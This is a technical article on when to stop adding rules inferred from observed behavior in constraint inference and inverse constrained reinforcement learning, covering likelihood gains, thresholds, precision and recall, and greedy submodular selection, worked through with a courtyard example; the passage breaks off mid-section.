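# When to stop adding rules inferred from observed behavior

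## Why adding rules almost always improves the fit

Rule inference from behavior means working out which rules a person, group or machine follows by watching what they do. Roboticists use it to recover unwritten safety limits, and researchers on social norms use it to model how newcomers learn local customs. The observer records some runs of behavior, called demonstrations, compares them with what an agent not bound by the unknown rules would have done, and proposes rules that explain the difference.

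If nobody broke a rule while the observer was watching, adding that rule almost always makes the recorded behavior look more probable, whether or not the rule is real. The observer therefore can't tell from the fit when the list of rules is long enough. Researchers have tried several remedies for this problem: stopping when the next rule improves the fit only slightly, penalizing each added rule, limiting the share of false rules, assigning probabilities to many possible sets of rules, and accepting only what the demonstrations guarantee.

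### Detours as evidence

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the basic inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is quicker, but an expert takes the upper one because a lion sits on the lower one. A learner who knows about the reward but not the lion can notice that the expert gave up reward and conclude that the lower bridge is off limits for some reason.

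The learner never sees anyone meet the lion. Most work on the subject also assumes that the learner sees no violations, since recording them can be difficult or dangerous, as Zhang, Chou and Chiu point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). They sort current methods into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control looks for constraints under which the demonstrated runs are the best available, at least compared with similar runs, and it usually needs exact equations for how the system moves. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning typically alternates between training an agent under the current guess about the constraints and revising that guess. This works without such equations but takes many trial runs. The likelihood calculation below belongs to the second family.

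Social norms fit the same scheme. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) treats a norm as a function that sorts an agent's history into compliance or violation. Its prohibitions forbid an effect at all times, and its obligations require an agent to bring something about within a time limit, such as cleaning a river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds enforcement, defining a norm as a public classification of behavior as permissible or not, backed by sanctions that others can see. A sanction is direct evidence that a rule exists, whereas compliance only narrows the list of possible rules. In *NormGym*'s simulated communities, the best language model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes, and the models learned far more readily from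 being sanctioned themselves than from watching other agents.

### The probability of a run

The observer needs to predict what would have happened without the rule to judge whether a detour is surprising. This prediction usually starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task by the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory.

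A constraint rules out some combinations of state and action. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general driving model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, a speed limit may rule out anything above 100 km/h, while a car's engine rules out the highest accelerations. Both are constraints, and in both cases the excluded behavior is missing from the record of what the driver did. The constraints in this calculation are hard rules, which nobody breaks, rather than soft rules, which people sometimes break at a penalty.

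Scobee and Sastry take their model of behavior from earlier work on inferring rewards. The probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route whose R is one unit lower than another's is about 0.37 times as likely. Better routes are therefore more likely, but every possible route has a nonzero probability, which suits human behavior because people seldom optimize perfectly.

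The base model includes none of the unknown rules. It needs a reward, which researchers generally assume they know. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so fixing the reward makes the problem manageable. Sometimes the observer can estimate the reward instead. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry estimated it from people crossing an empty floor, then used it to look for an obstacle in the paths of people crossing the same floor later. Everything that follows depends on the base model being about right. If people dislike wet grass and the model leaves that out, their avoidance of the grass will look like obedience to a rule.

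Under a set C of hard rules, every trajectory that breaks a rule gets probability zero. The others keep their relative odds, but the observer now divides by Z(C), which is the sum Z restricted to permitted trajectories. Since Z(C) is smaller than Z, each permitted trajectory becomes more probable.

### What one more rule adds

The likelihood of a set of rules is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations once those rules are in it. For N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, none of which breaks a rule in C, it is

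P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

If the observed behavior breaks a candidate rule even once, any set containing that rule has a likelihood of zero, so the observer can discard the rule. The likelihoods of the remaining sets have the same numerator and differ only in Z(C), so the set with the smallest Z(C) fits best.

Now take a further rule that no demonstration breaks. Let s be the probability that a trajectory drawn from the current model, with the rules in C already in place, would break it. Adding the rule removes exactly that share of the probability. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, write out the step, which in the present notation is

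Z(C with the new rule) = (1 − s) × Z(C)

Each demonstration becomes more probable by the factor 1/(1 − s). Taking logarithms, which turn products into sums, gives the gain in fit:

gain per demonstration = −ln(1 − s)

The share s lies between 0 and 1, so the gain is never negative. It is zero only if the model already assigned no probability to breaking the rule. When s is small, the gain is close to s, so a rule against something that 2% of walkers would otherwise do adds about 0.02 per demonstration.

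In the formula, the gain depends on how much of the expected behavior a rule removes, not on whether the rule is real, so a sweeping rule produces a larger gain than a narrow one whenever both are unbroken. Stocking and colleagues recommend candidates of equal size because a large forbidden region can "explain away" more of what looks like poor performance than a small one.

Over N demonstrations the total gain is N times as large, and it can be written in a second way:

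total gain = −N ln(1 − s) = −ln[(1 − s)^N]

If N agents obey the rules in C but are free to break the new one, the chance that none of them happens to break it is (1 − s)^N. Stocking and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that demonstrations respect a candidate rule by coincidence. The total gain in fit is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so a gain of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20, and a gain of 0.7 to about 1 in 2. The probability that the rule is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the rule was before anyone observed the behavior.

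Many papers measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the observed trajectories, of the logarithm of the ratio of observed frequency to predicted probability, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Adding a rule doesn't change the observed frequencies, but it multiplies the predicted probability of each observed trajectory by 1/(1 − s). The divergence therefore falls by −ln(1 − s), which is exactly the gain per demonstration. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the total gain grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the average per demonstration does not.

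All of this is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the approach to environments where outcomes are random, and each candidate constraint still rescales the likelihood of the demonstrations by its own factor.

### The courtyard

Suppose an observer watches 20 people walk through a courtyard, one after another. The observer has a list of 50 possible rules, the candidate pool, and a base model of how people would cross if none of the 50 were in force. The walkers break 46 of the candidates, which eliminates them. The remaining four forbid crossing the lawn, using the side gate, touching the fountain and stepping on the terrace. Nobody does any of these, although the base model gives each a chance of happening on a given walk (0.30 for the lawn, 0.10 for the gate, 0.02 for the fountain and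 0.02 for the terrace). To keep the sums simple, no walk under the base model includes more than one of these acts.

The lawn, the gate and the fountain really are off limits, though the observer doesn't know this. The terrace is open to everyone, but these 20 people had no reason to go there.

If the observer adds the four rules in this order, the numbers come out as follows.

| Rule | Base probability | Share s of what remains | Gain per walk | Total gain, 20 walks | Chance of 20 lucky walks | Real? |
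|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the lawn | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.357 | 7.13 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Do not use the side gate | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 3.08 | 0.046 | Yes |
| Do not touch the fountain | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.68 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Keep off the terrace | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |

The third column shows the share of the remaining probability that each rule forbids when it is added. The lawn rule leaves 0.70 of the original probability, so the gate rule forbids 0.10/0.70, or about 0.143, of what remains. The fountain rule then forbids 0.02 of the remaining 0.60, and the terrace rule 0.02 of the remaining 0.58. Together the four rules forbid 0.44 of the base model's probability, which is their covered probability. Their combined gain is −20 ln(0.56), or about 11.60, in whatever order the observer adds them.

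The lawn is an easy case because 20 people free to cross it would all stay off only about once in 1,250 tries. The gate is less clear. In the last two rows, the false rule about the terrace improves the fit slightly more than the true rule about the fountain, but only because it is added later, when less probability remains. If the observer swaps the two rules, their gains swap as well. These 20 walks can't distinguish the two rules, so any method that does must use something besides the likelihood.

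### Forbidding everything unseen

An observer who only maximizes the likelihood will accept all four rules. Scobee and Sastry observe that if the pool instead contains every possible combination of states and actions, the best-fitting choice is always to forbid every combination absent from the demonstrations. In the courtyard, that would ban every paving stone that none of the 20 people stepped on. The resulting model fits the record as well as any set of hard rules can, but it is useless as an account of what is allowed.

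Shah and colleagues simulated 20 runs across a six-by-six grid, half by agents that preferred grass and half by agents that preferred rocks, with water off limits to both. Each tile that no run visited gave the algorithm a candidate rule forbidding that tile. The algorithm correctly marked the water as off limits, but it also marked several ordinary tiles, even though it discards rules that improve the fit very little. The researchers attribute these errors to the demonstrations' limited coverage of the grid.

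*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the field's goal as finding the minimal set of constraints that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, since different sets can explain the same demonstrations. Taken literally, this goal still gives the wrong answer in the courtyard, because only one set of candidates reaches the maximum likelihood and it contains the terrace. Looking for a minimal set helps only if the observer is willing to give up some fit for a shorter list, and the observer must then decide how much.

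Scobee and Sastry mention three remedies: restricting the pool to plausible rules, penalizing large sets, and adding rules one at a time with a test for when to stop. They chose the last. Restricting the pool is sensible where the observer knows the setting well, but a plausible rule can still be false. The courtyard's pool has only 50 rules, all of them plausible, and one false rule still gets added.

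The false rule doesn't lower the likelihood of the walks already recorded, but if anyone steps on the terrace in a new set of walks, the likelihood of that whole set falls to zero. Someone who obeys the three real rules has about a 3.4% chance of stepping on the terrace in each walk, so 20 further walks would expose the mistake about half the time.

### False rules and missed rules

An observer can accept a false rule, one that does not govern the people observed, or miss a real one. Precision is the share of accepted rules that are real, and recall is the share of real rules that the observer accepts. *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (2024) uses both measures, but counts a learned rule as correct if the real rules logically imply it, even if it is not on the list of real rules.

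In the courtyard, an observer who accepts only the lawn rule has perfect precision and a recall of one third. Adding the gate rule raises recall to two thirds, and adding the fountain rule makes recall perfect too. Adding the terrace rule then lowers precision to 0.75. The observer should stop after the third rule but can't tell this from the gains in fit, because the fourth gain is slightly larger than the third.

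Low precision can accompany high recall on a larger scale. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had a simulated newcomer watch three experienced agents who followed five norms, drawn from a pool of 68 candidates. A quarter of the way through, the newcomer's precision was 0.47 and its recall 0.25. By the end, recall had risen to 0.83 but precision had fallen to 0.32, so roughly two out of three accepted norms were false. One cause was what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, the newcomer inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty, when regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. Another cause was overlap between candidates, some of which logically implied others. More observation does not correct the accidental prohibitions as long as the circumstances that produce the avoidance stay the same.

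Recall suffers when a real rule forbids something that nobody would do anyway, because the rule covers almost no probability and its gain is almost zero. Scobee and Sastry's test grid forbade diagonal moves up and to the left, but the agents were heading right, so the algorithm never inferred the rule. For this reason, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, do not report missed rules. They argue that if no sensible path goes near a blocked corner, the demonstrations contain no information about it, and counting the omission as a failure is misleading. That is a fair way to judge the algorithm, but the missed rules may matter to anyone who plans to use the learned rules in a place where the sensible paths run differently.

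The term "false positive rate" also has more than one meaning in this literature, which makes results harder to compare across papers. Scobee and Sastry use it for the share of accepted rules that are false, or 1 minus precision. Shah and colleagues report an average precision of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.02. By Scobee and Sastry's definition the rate would be 0.13, so 0.02 must be the share of permitted states that the algorithm wrongly forbids. Glazier and colleagues divide by the "number of constraints" but do not specify whether these are the learned constraints or the real ones. The choice of denominator can make the same result look poor or excellent. An observer who accepts all four courtyard rules has made one mistake, which is 25% of the 4 accepted rules but only about 2% of the 47 candidates that are not real rules.

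## Stopping when the next rule explains too little

The simplest approach is to set a minimum gain in fit and stop adding rules when no remaining candidate reaches it. Later researchers took up the version that Scobee and Sastry presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, and Anwar and colleagues used it as the starting point for their own method.

The main argument for a minimum gain is that a rule with a tiny gain hardly changes what the observer expects people to do. If the minimum is 0.1 per demonstration, adding any one omitted rule would make a recorded walk at most about 10.5% more probable, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. An observer who mainly wants to predict where people will walk loses little by omitting such a rule, and avoids many false rules that happen to fit.

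### The algorithm

Scobee and Sastry fill the candidate pool with what they call minimal constraints. Each one forbids a single state (being in a certain place), a single action (making a certain move) or a single feature (any behavior with a certain property, such as being on grass). The algorithm starts with no rules and repeats four steps:

1. Predict how agents would behave under the rules accepted so far.
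2. For each candidate that no demonstration breaks, work out the share s of predicted trajectories that would break it.
3. Take the candidate with the largest share and calculate how far it would lower the KL divergence between observed and predicted behavior.
4. If the fall is no larger than a threshold d, stop without adding the candidate. Otherwise add it and go back to step 1.

The second step needed a new calculation. The standard method for this kind of model gives the expected number of times an agent does something, so a person who paces back and forth across the lawn counts several times. One crossing is enough to break the rule, so Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation to count each trajectory only once. This puts every kind of rule on the same scale and lets the algorithm compare a ban on a place directly with a ban on a move.

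The algorithm is greedy because it takes the best single rule at each step and never reconsiders it. Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting set covers at least a certain fraction of the probability that the best set of the same size covers. They object to penalizing large sets instead because the observer might have to examine every combination of rules. A pool of 50 rules has about 10^15 combinations, whereas a greedy search makes at most 1,275 evaluations. A greedy search could apply a penalty too, so this is a good reason to search greedily but not a reason to avoid penalties.

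### Why the threshold uses KL divergence

Although the aim is to make the demonstrations probable, Scobee and Sastry base the cutoff on KL divergence, because the demonstrations' probability depends on how many there are. If every walk has a probability of 0.1, ten walks together have a probability of 10^−10 and a hundred have 10^−100, although the model describes each walk equally well. KL divergence depends only on each trajectory's share of the demonstrations, so the same threshold can apply to small and large datasets.

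*Inducing Features of Random Fields* (Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty, 1995) took a similar approach earlier to model English spelling. It added one feature at a time, choosing whichever would lower the KL divergence most. Each feature has a weight that makes strings containing it more or less likely. A lowercase letter followed directly by a capital received a weight of −5.81, which works like a soft rule by making a string about 330 times less likely for each occurrence. If a feature never occurs in the data, the best weight is minus infinity, the feature becomes a hard rule, and the paper's formula for the gain reduces to −ln(1 − s).

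They also warned that a model with enough features can match its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Yet their algorithm repeats its steps without a test for when to stop, such as Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

### The grid experiment

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with constraints they had chosen. Agents started in the bottom-left corner and headed for the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions and preferring short routes. Some cells had a feature labeled green or blue.

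With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm accepted a ban on a feature, then a ban on an action, then bans on individual cells. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, shows six rules in all. They matched real constraints, but the algorithm did not infer the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left.

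Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent sets of demonstrations for each setting. A larger share of the accepted rules were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the record closely even though many of the accepted rules were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because it produced few false rules when there were enough demonstrations and still kept the KL divergence fairly low.

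They could make this choice because they knew the real constraints. An observer of real people usually can't count the false rules at each threshold, and has to hope that a threshold chosen on one grid suits another setting.

### People walking around an obstacle

The second experiment used the same threshold on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and considered only rules of the form "do not enter this square". The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor but did not mark every square the obstacle covered. Once it had marked some of them, few predicted routes reached the rest, so the gain from forbidding those too fell below the threshold.

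The algorithm also marked three squares that were not part of the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry note that finding the obstacle squares it missed would require a lower threshold, which might also add more falsely marked squares.

In the dissertation, Scobee reports that the inferred rules predicted the volunteers' paths better than the true constraints did, because they shifted more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle. Scobee suggests that something missing from the model may have affected how people walked. That is plausible, but the better fit is weak evidence for it, because any false rule that nobody breaks improves the fit to the walks it came from. New walks would be a better test. If the volunteers avoided the three squares by coincidence, later walkers would eventually step on them, whereas a shared habit would keep most later walkers away too.

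### The smallest rule that a threshold can find

The threshold implies a minimum size for any rule the algorithm can find. The algorithm accepts a rule only if its gain per demonstration, −ln(1 − s), is greater than d. Rearranging gives

s > 1 − e^(−d)

For d = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 0.095, so a rule must forbid at least 9.5% of the behavior that the model still predicts.

The observer can estimate these shares before watching anyone. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) do this by simulating the base model many times and counting violations. They used 10,000 runs in a test with a simulated pendulum. Under the error bound they cite, an estimate from that many independent runs has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being off by more than two percentage points. Because the estimates don't depend on the demonstrations,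 an observer who knows the base model and the candidate pool can list in advance the rules that a given threshold could never accept.

The number of demonstrations, N, does not appear in the formula for the minimum share. It does affect how easily a false rule can pass. For a rule exactly at the minimum share, the chance (1 − s)^N that nobody breaks it by coincidence becomes

chance level = e^(−dN)

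With d = 0.1, the chance level is about 0.37 for 10 demonstrations and 0.00005 for 100. False rules can therefore easily arise by chance with only 10 demonstrations, which fits what Scobee and Sastry saw on the grid. If each of the 16 volunteers contributed one walk, the chance level was about 0.20, so coincidence could explain some of the three false squares.

Extra demonstrations rule out coincidences, but they don't help the algorithm find a real rule below the minimum share. The gain per demonstration measures how much a rule changes predicted behavior, while the total gain measures how strong the evidence for the rule is. Scobee and Sastry wanted a criterion that didn't depend on the number of demonstrations, which makes sense for predicting behavior. But the strength of evidence should depend on that number, so a fixed threshold on the gain per demonstration is too lenient when there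 are few demonstrations and too strict when there are many.

The strict threshold still protects against small errors in the base model, though it also misses real rules whose effects are equally small. Suppose the base model predicts that 3% of walkers will cut across a certain corner, but nobody wants to because it is always muddy. If the model were right, the chance that 300 walkers in a row would avoid the corner would be about 1 in 9,000. A test based only on the strength of evidence would wrongly conclude that cutting the corner is banned, and watching more people would make that conclusion look more certain. With d = 0.1, the algorithm leaves the ban out however many people walk by.

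Instead of fixing d in advance, an observer could stop when the gains suddenly drop, but this can miss a real rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* applied the greedy method to 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where 10% of moves went in a random wrong direction. The first three rules raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed the fifth rule, which was real. The sixth rule the method added was false and forbade something right at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

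### The courtyard with a threshold of 0.1

In the courtyard, the algorithm first accepts the lawn rule, with a gain of 0.357 per walk, and then the gate rule, with a gain of 0.154. The fountain and terrace rules now tie, because each would forbid 0.02 of the remaining 0.60, or 3.3%. Either would add a gain of only 0.034, so the algorithm stops. It has found two of the three real rules and no false ones.

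Any threshold from 0.034 up to 0.154 gives the same two rules as 0.1. But no threshold gives the correct three, because one low enough to admit the fountain rule also admits the terrace rule.

More walks would distinguish the fountain from the terrace, but the algorithm would still reject the fountain rule. After 300 walks, someone would almost certainly have stepped on the terrace, eliminating that rule. If people were free to touch the fountain, the chance that nobody would have done so by then is about 1 in 26,000. But the fountain rule would still forbid only 3.3% of the remaining behavior. For it to reach the minimum share, the other accepted rules would have to forbid about 79% of what the base model predicts, and the lawn and gate rules together forbid 40%.

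The answer also depends on how the observer divides the courtyard. Suppose the pool contains one rule for each quarter of the lawn, each with a base probability of 0.075, and each walk across the lawn touches only one quarter. The gate rule now has the largest gain, 0.105, and just passes. Each quarter of the lawn then accounts for 8.3% of what remains, which is too little to pass, so the algorithm accepts only the gate rule. Nobody has walked on the lawn, and the evidence against a coincidence is as strong as before, but the algorithm never evaluates the four quarters together.

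### Later use in MOCI

Shah and colleagues adopt the threshold in Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), their 2026 method for agents who have different preferences but obey the same constraints. MOCI alternates between estimating the agents' preferences and adding constraints greedily. Shah and colleagues call choosing the threshold arguably the most critical step in using the method.

They divide the log-likelihood by the number of trajectories for the same reason as Scobee and Sastry, so that one threshold works for datasets of different sizes. However, their written algorithm leaves out the division and compares the threshold with the total gain. For anyone who implements the written steps with 20 trajectories, a threshold of 0.05 on the total gain is only 0.0025 per trajectory, which lowers the minimum share from 4.9% to about 0.25%.

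Shah and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2.0 on a five-by-five grid. The false positive rate fell and then leveled off as the number of demonstrations grew, and it was consistently lowest with the threshold of 2.0. They take the stable rates as proof that dividing by the number of trajectories works. The rates may also have stabilized partly because MOCI considers only cells that no agent has visited, and each new demonstration can only shorten that list.

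The table gives the four thresholds as minimum shares, with Scobee and Sastry's 0.1 for comparison. The last column applies each threshold to the 20 courtyard walks.

| Threshold d | Minimum share | Chance level, 10 demonstrations | Chance level, 100 demonstrations | Rules accepted in the courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.37 | All four |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.61 | 0.007 | Lawn, gate |
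| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | Lawn, gate |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.007 | Below 0.00001 | None |
| 2.0 | 86.5% | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | None |

These minimum shares apply to MOCI when every type of agent is equally likely to break the rule. Otherwise, MOCI in effect averages the gain over the types. If half the agents would cross a tile on 18% of their runs and the other half never would, the average gain is about 0.099, just below a threshold of 0.1.

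At a threshold of 2.0, MOCI forbids a cell only if it lies on at least 86.5% of the predicted routes. Few cells on an open grid lie on that many, so the low false positive rate may mean only that the algorithm accepts hardly any rules. The comparison of the four thresholds covers false positives but not missed constraints, so it can't show which threshold is best. Shah and colleagues do report recall for a threshold of 0.05, which gave their precision of 0.87. Over 50 repetitions, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average.

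They also explain that the same threshold can have different effects in different places, because forbidding a cell at a chokepoint changes the likelihood a lot, while forbidding one in an open area with many alternative routes changes it very little. Even so, they cite 0.01 to 2 as an effective range for the threshold. In the courtyard, a threshold at the low end of that range admits the false rule about the terrace, and one at the high end excludes even the lawn rule, which has the strongest evidence of the four.

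## What the guarantee for greedy selection covers

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never removes a rule it has accepted, so a poor early choice can make the final list worse. They prove that, however many rules the algorithm has accepted, those rules cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would cover. This guarantee holds for any pool of candidates, but it applies to a list of a given length and doesn't establish how long the list should be, which an observer needs to know to decide when to stop.

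### Overlapping rules

The order of selection matters only when rules overlap. In the courtyard, no walk breaks two of the four rules, so greedy selection finds the best set of every length.

In another example, set in a garden, the base model predicts that 30% of visitors will enter the orchard and another 30% will go to the pond. A gravel path leads only to these two places. The model predicts that 32% of visitors will take the path, half to the orchard and half to the pond, and that the rest of the orchard and pond visitors will use other routes. The observer has three candidate rules, and nobody breaks any of them.

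| Rule | Covers alone | Adds after the gravel rule | Adds after the gravel and orchard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay off the gravel path | 0.32 | – | – |
| Stay out of the orchard | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| Stay away from the pond | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A greedy observer starts with the gravel rule, because it covers the most, then adds the orchard rule for a total of 0.46. The orchard and pond rules together would have covered 0.60.

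This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to choose the k sets whose union has the most weight. Here each rule is the set of trajectories it forbids, and a trajectory's weight is its probability under the base model. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best k sets.

Covered probability is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. If F(S) is the probability covered by a set of rules S, and T is a larger set that contains S, then for any rule r outside T

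F(S with r) − F(S) ≥ F(T with r) − F(T)

A rule adds only the trajectories that no accepted rule already forbids, and a longer list leaves fewer of them. Covered probability is also monotone, meaning that adding a rule never lowers it.

### The bound and its proof

After i greedy steps, Scobee and Sastry's bound is

F(greedy set) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/i)^i] × F(best set of i rules)

The factor in brackets is 1 for one rule, 0.75 for two, 0.704 for three and 0.651 for ten. It falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as the list grows. The greedy pair in the garden covers 77% of what the best pair covers, just above the guaranteed 75%.

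To prove the guarantee, let O be the best set of i rules, let S be the rules accepted so far, and let the gap be F(O) − F(S).

1. Adding all of O to S would raise the coverage by at least the gap, because S and O together cover at least as much as O alone.
2. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each rule in O to S separately must sum to at least that much. There are i of these rules, so at least one of them would close 1/i of the gap or more.
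3. The greedy choice has the largest gain of all the candidates, so it closes at least 1/i of the gap too.

Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/i of the previous gap. The gap starts at F(O), so after i steps it is at most (1 − 1/i)^i × F(O), which gives the bound.

The general result for monotone submodular functions comes from *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978). Scobee and Sastry rely on the version for weighted coverage that Hochbaum and Pathria (1998) proved in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*.

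More computation gives a better guarantee for short lists. The method in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) tries every possible set of q starting items and completes each one greedily. For a list of three rules, trying every possible first rule raises the guarantee from 0.704 to 0.833, but takes roughly 50 times the work if the pool has 50 candidates. Nemhauser and Wolsey also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more for the same order of effort. For long lists, Uriel Feige showed that no efficient algorithm can improve on 0.632, even for coverage problems, unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

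Greedy selection also suits an observer who doesn't know in advance how many rules to accept, because it produces a single ordered list and the bound holds wherever the observer cuts it. In *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) asked whether another order could do better. At every length, the best set is worth at most 1.582 times the greedy one, which is the reciprocal of the same bound. Their method improves this factor to 1.373 by building toward one target set for several steps instead of choosing afresh at each step. They also prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 1.25. The improved method needs the best set of every size as an input, so it mainly suits small pools.

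### Coverage and correctness

The guarantee doesn't determine how many rules to accept, because a list that is far too long satisfies the bound as well as a short one does. In the courtyard, the full list of four rules satisfies it even though one of them, the rule about the terrace, is false.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the accepted rules are in force, because it compares them with the set that covers the most, which may not be the set in force. In the courtyard, the fountain and terrace rules tie for third place, so the observer may end up with three rules that cover as much as any three could, even though one of them is false.

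The problem is worse in the garden example. Suppose the orchard and the pond are closed and the gravel path is open. Nobody takes the path, because it leads only to places that visitors can't enter. The greedy observer first accepts the false rule that the path is closed, and then needs all three rules to reach the coverage that the two real ones have on their own. Observing more visitors won't help, because nobody who obeys the real rules will take the path.

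### Gains in log-likelihood can grow

Scobee and Sastry's guarantee concerns the covered probability, F(S), but their threshold applies to the gain in fit, which for a whole set S is −ln(1 − F(S)) per demonstration. The gain in fit rises whenever F rises, so both measures rank the candidates identically at each step. But the logarithmic function gets steeper as F approaches 1, so the gain in fit from adding a rule can grow even as the gain in coverage shrinks.

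If two rules each forbid 9% of the base model's behavior and don't overlap, the first one added gains −ln(0.91), or 0.094. The second then forbids 0.09 of the remaining 0.91, so it gains −ln(0.82/0.91), or 0.104. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm rejects the first rule and stops, although accepting it would have raised the second rule's gain above the threshold.

The effect grows with the number of rules. Ten such rules would together forbid 90% of predicted behavior and make every recorded run ten times as probable, a gain of 2.30 per demonstration. The algorithm accepts none of them, because each one gains only 0.094 when added first.

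An observer could avoid this inconsistency by setting the minimum on added coverage instead. A rule's added coverage never grows as other rules are added, so once every remaining candidate falls below the minimum, none can pass later. A minimum of 0.1 would still exclude all ten rules, but it would exclude them at any stage and in any order.

The 63% guarantee also weakens when translated into log-likelihood. With two rules, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 75% of the best pair's coverage, so if the best pair covers 0.99, the greedy pair covers at least 0.7425. The corresponding log-likelihood gains are 4.61 and 1.36, so the greedy pair is guaranteed only about 29% of the best pair's gain. When the best pair covers only 0.20, the greedy pair is still guaranteed about 73% of the gain.

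A separate guarantee covers functions whose returns only roughly diminish. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives it as 1 − e^(−γ), where γ, the submodularity ratio, is the lowest possible ratio of the sum of items' separate gains to their joint gain. A submodular function has a γ of 1, which gives the 63% guarantee. For the ten rules above, the separate gains add up to 0.94 and the joint gain is 2.30, so γ is about 0.41 and the guarantee is only 34%.

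### Subtracting a price for each rule

An observer who wants a shorter list can subtract a price for each rule and look for the set S with the highest score

g(S) − c(S)

where g is the benefit, here covered probability, and c is the total price. Kazemi, Minaee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Submodular Maximization at Scale*, recommend such a price to guard against overfitting. At a price of 0.03 per rule, the lawn adds 0.27 to the courtyard score and the gate adds 0.07, while the fountain and the terrace would each subtract 0.01. The best set is therefore the lawn and gate rules, as it was with the threshold of 0.1.

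The score is still submodular, but it is no longer monotone and can be negative, which rules out a guarantee of the form "at least 63% of the best score". *Regularized Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (Lu, Yang and Gao, 2021) explains that it is NP-hard to determine whether a submodular function that can take any sign ever exceeds zero. An algorithm that always reached some fixed fraction of the best score would answer this question, because it would return a positive score whenever one existed.

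*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly plain greedy selection can do when each item has a penalty subtracted from its value. In its example, one item with a large penalty has a slightly higher net value than any other but makes all the others redundant. The greedy algorithm takes it and stops, although k items with small penalties would together have been worth almost k times as much.

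The same thing can happen with rules. Suppose three short rules, against cycling, ball games and dogs, each cover a separate 10% of predicted visits to a park and each carry a penalty of 0.04. One long rule forbids all three and carries a penalty of 0.23. The long rule scores 0.07 and each short rule scores 0.06, so plain greedy selection picks the long rule, and the short rules then add no coverage. Together, the three short rules would have scored 0.18.

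Harshaw and colleagues' remedy, distorted greedy, gives the benefit less weight at first and raises the weight as the algorithm proceeds. The observer sets a maximum number of rules k, and the algorithm runs for k rounds, numbered i = 0 to k − 1. For submodular g, each round has three steps:

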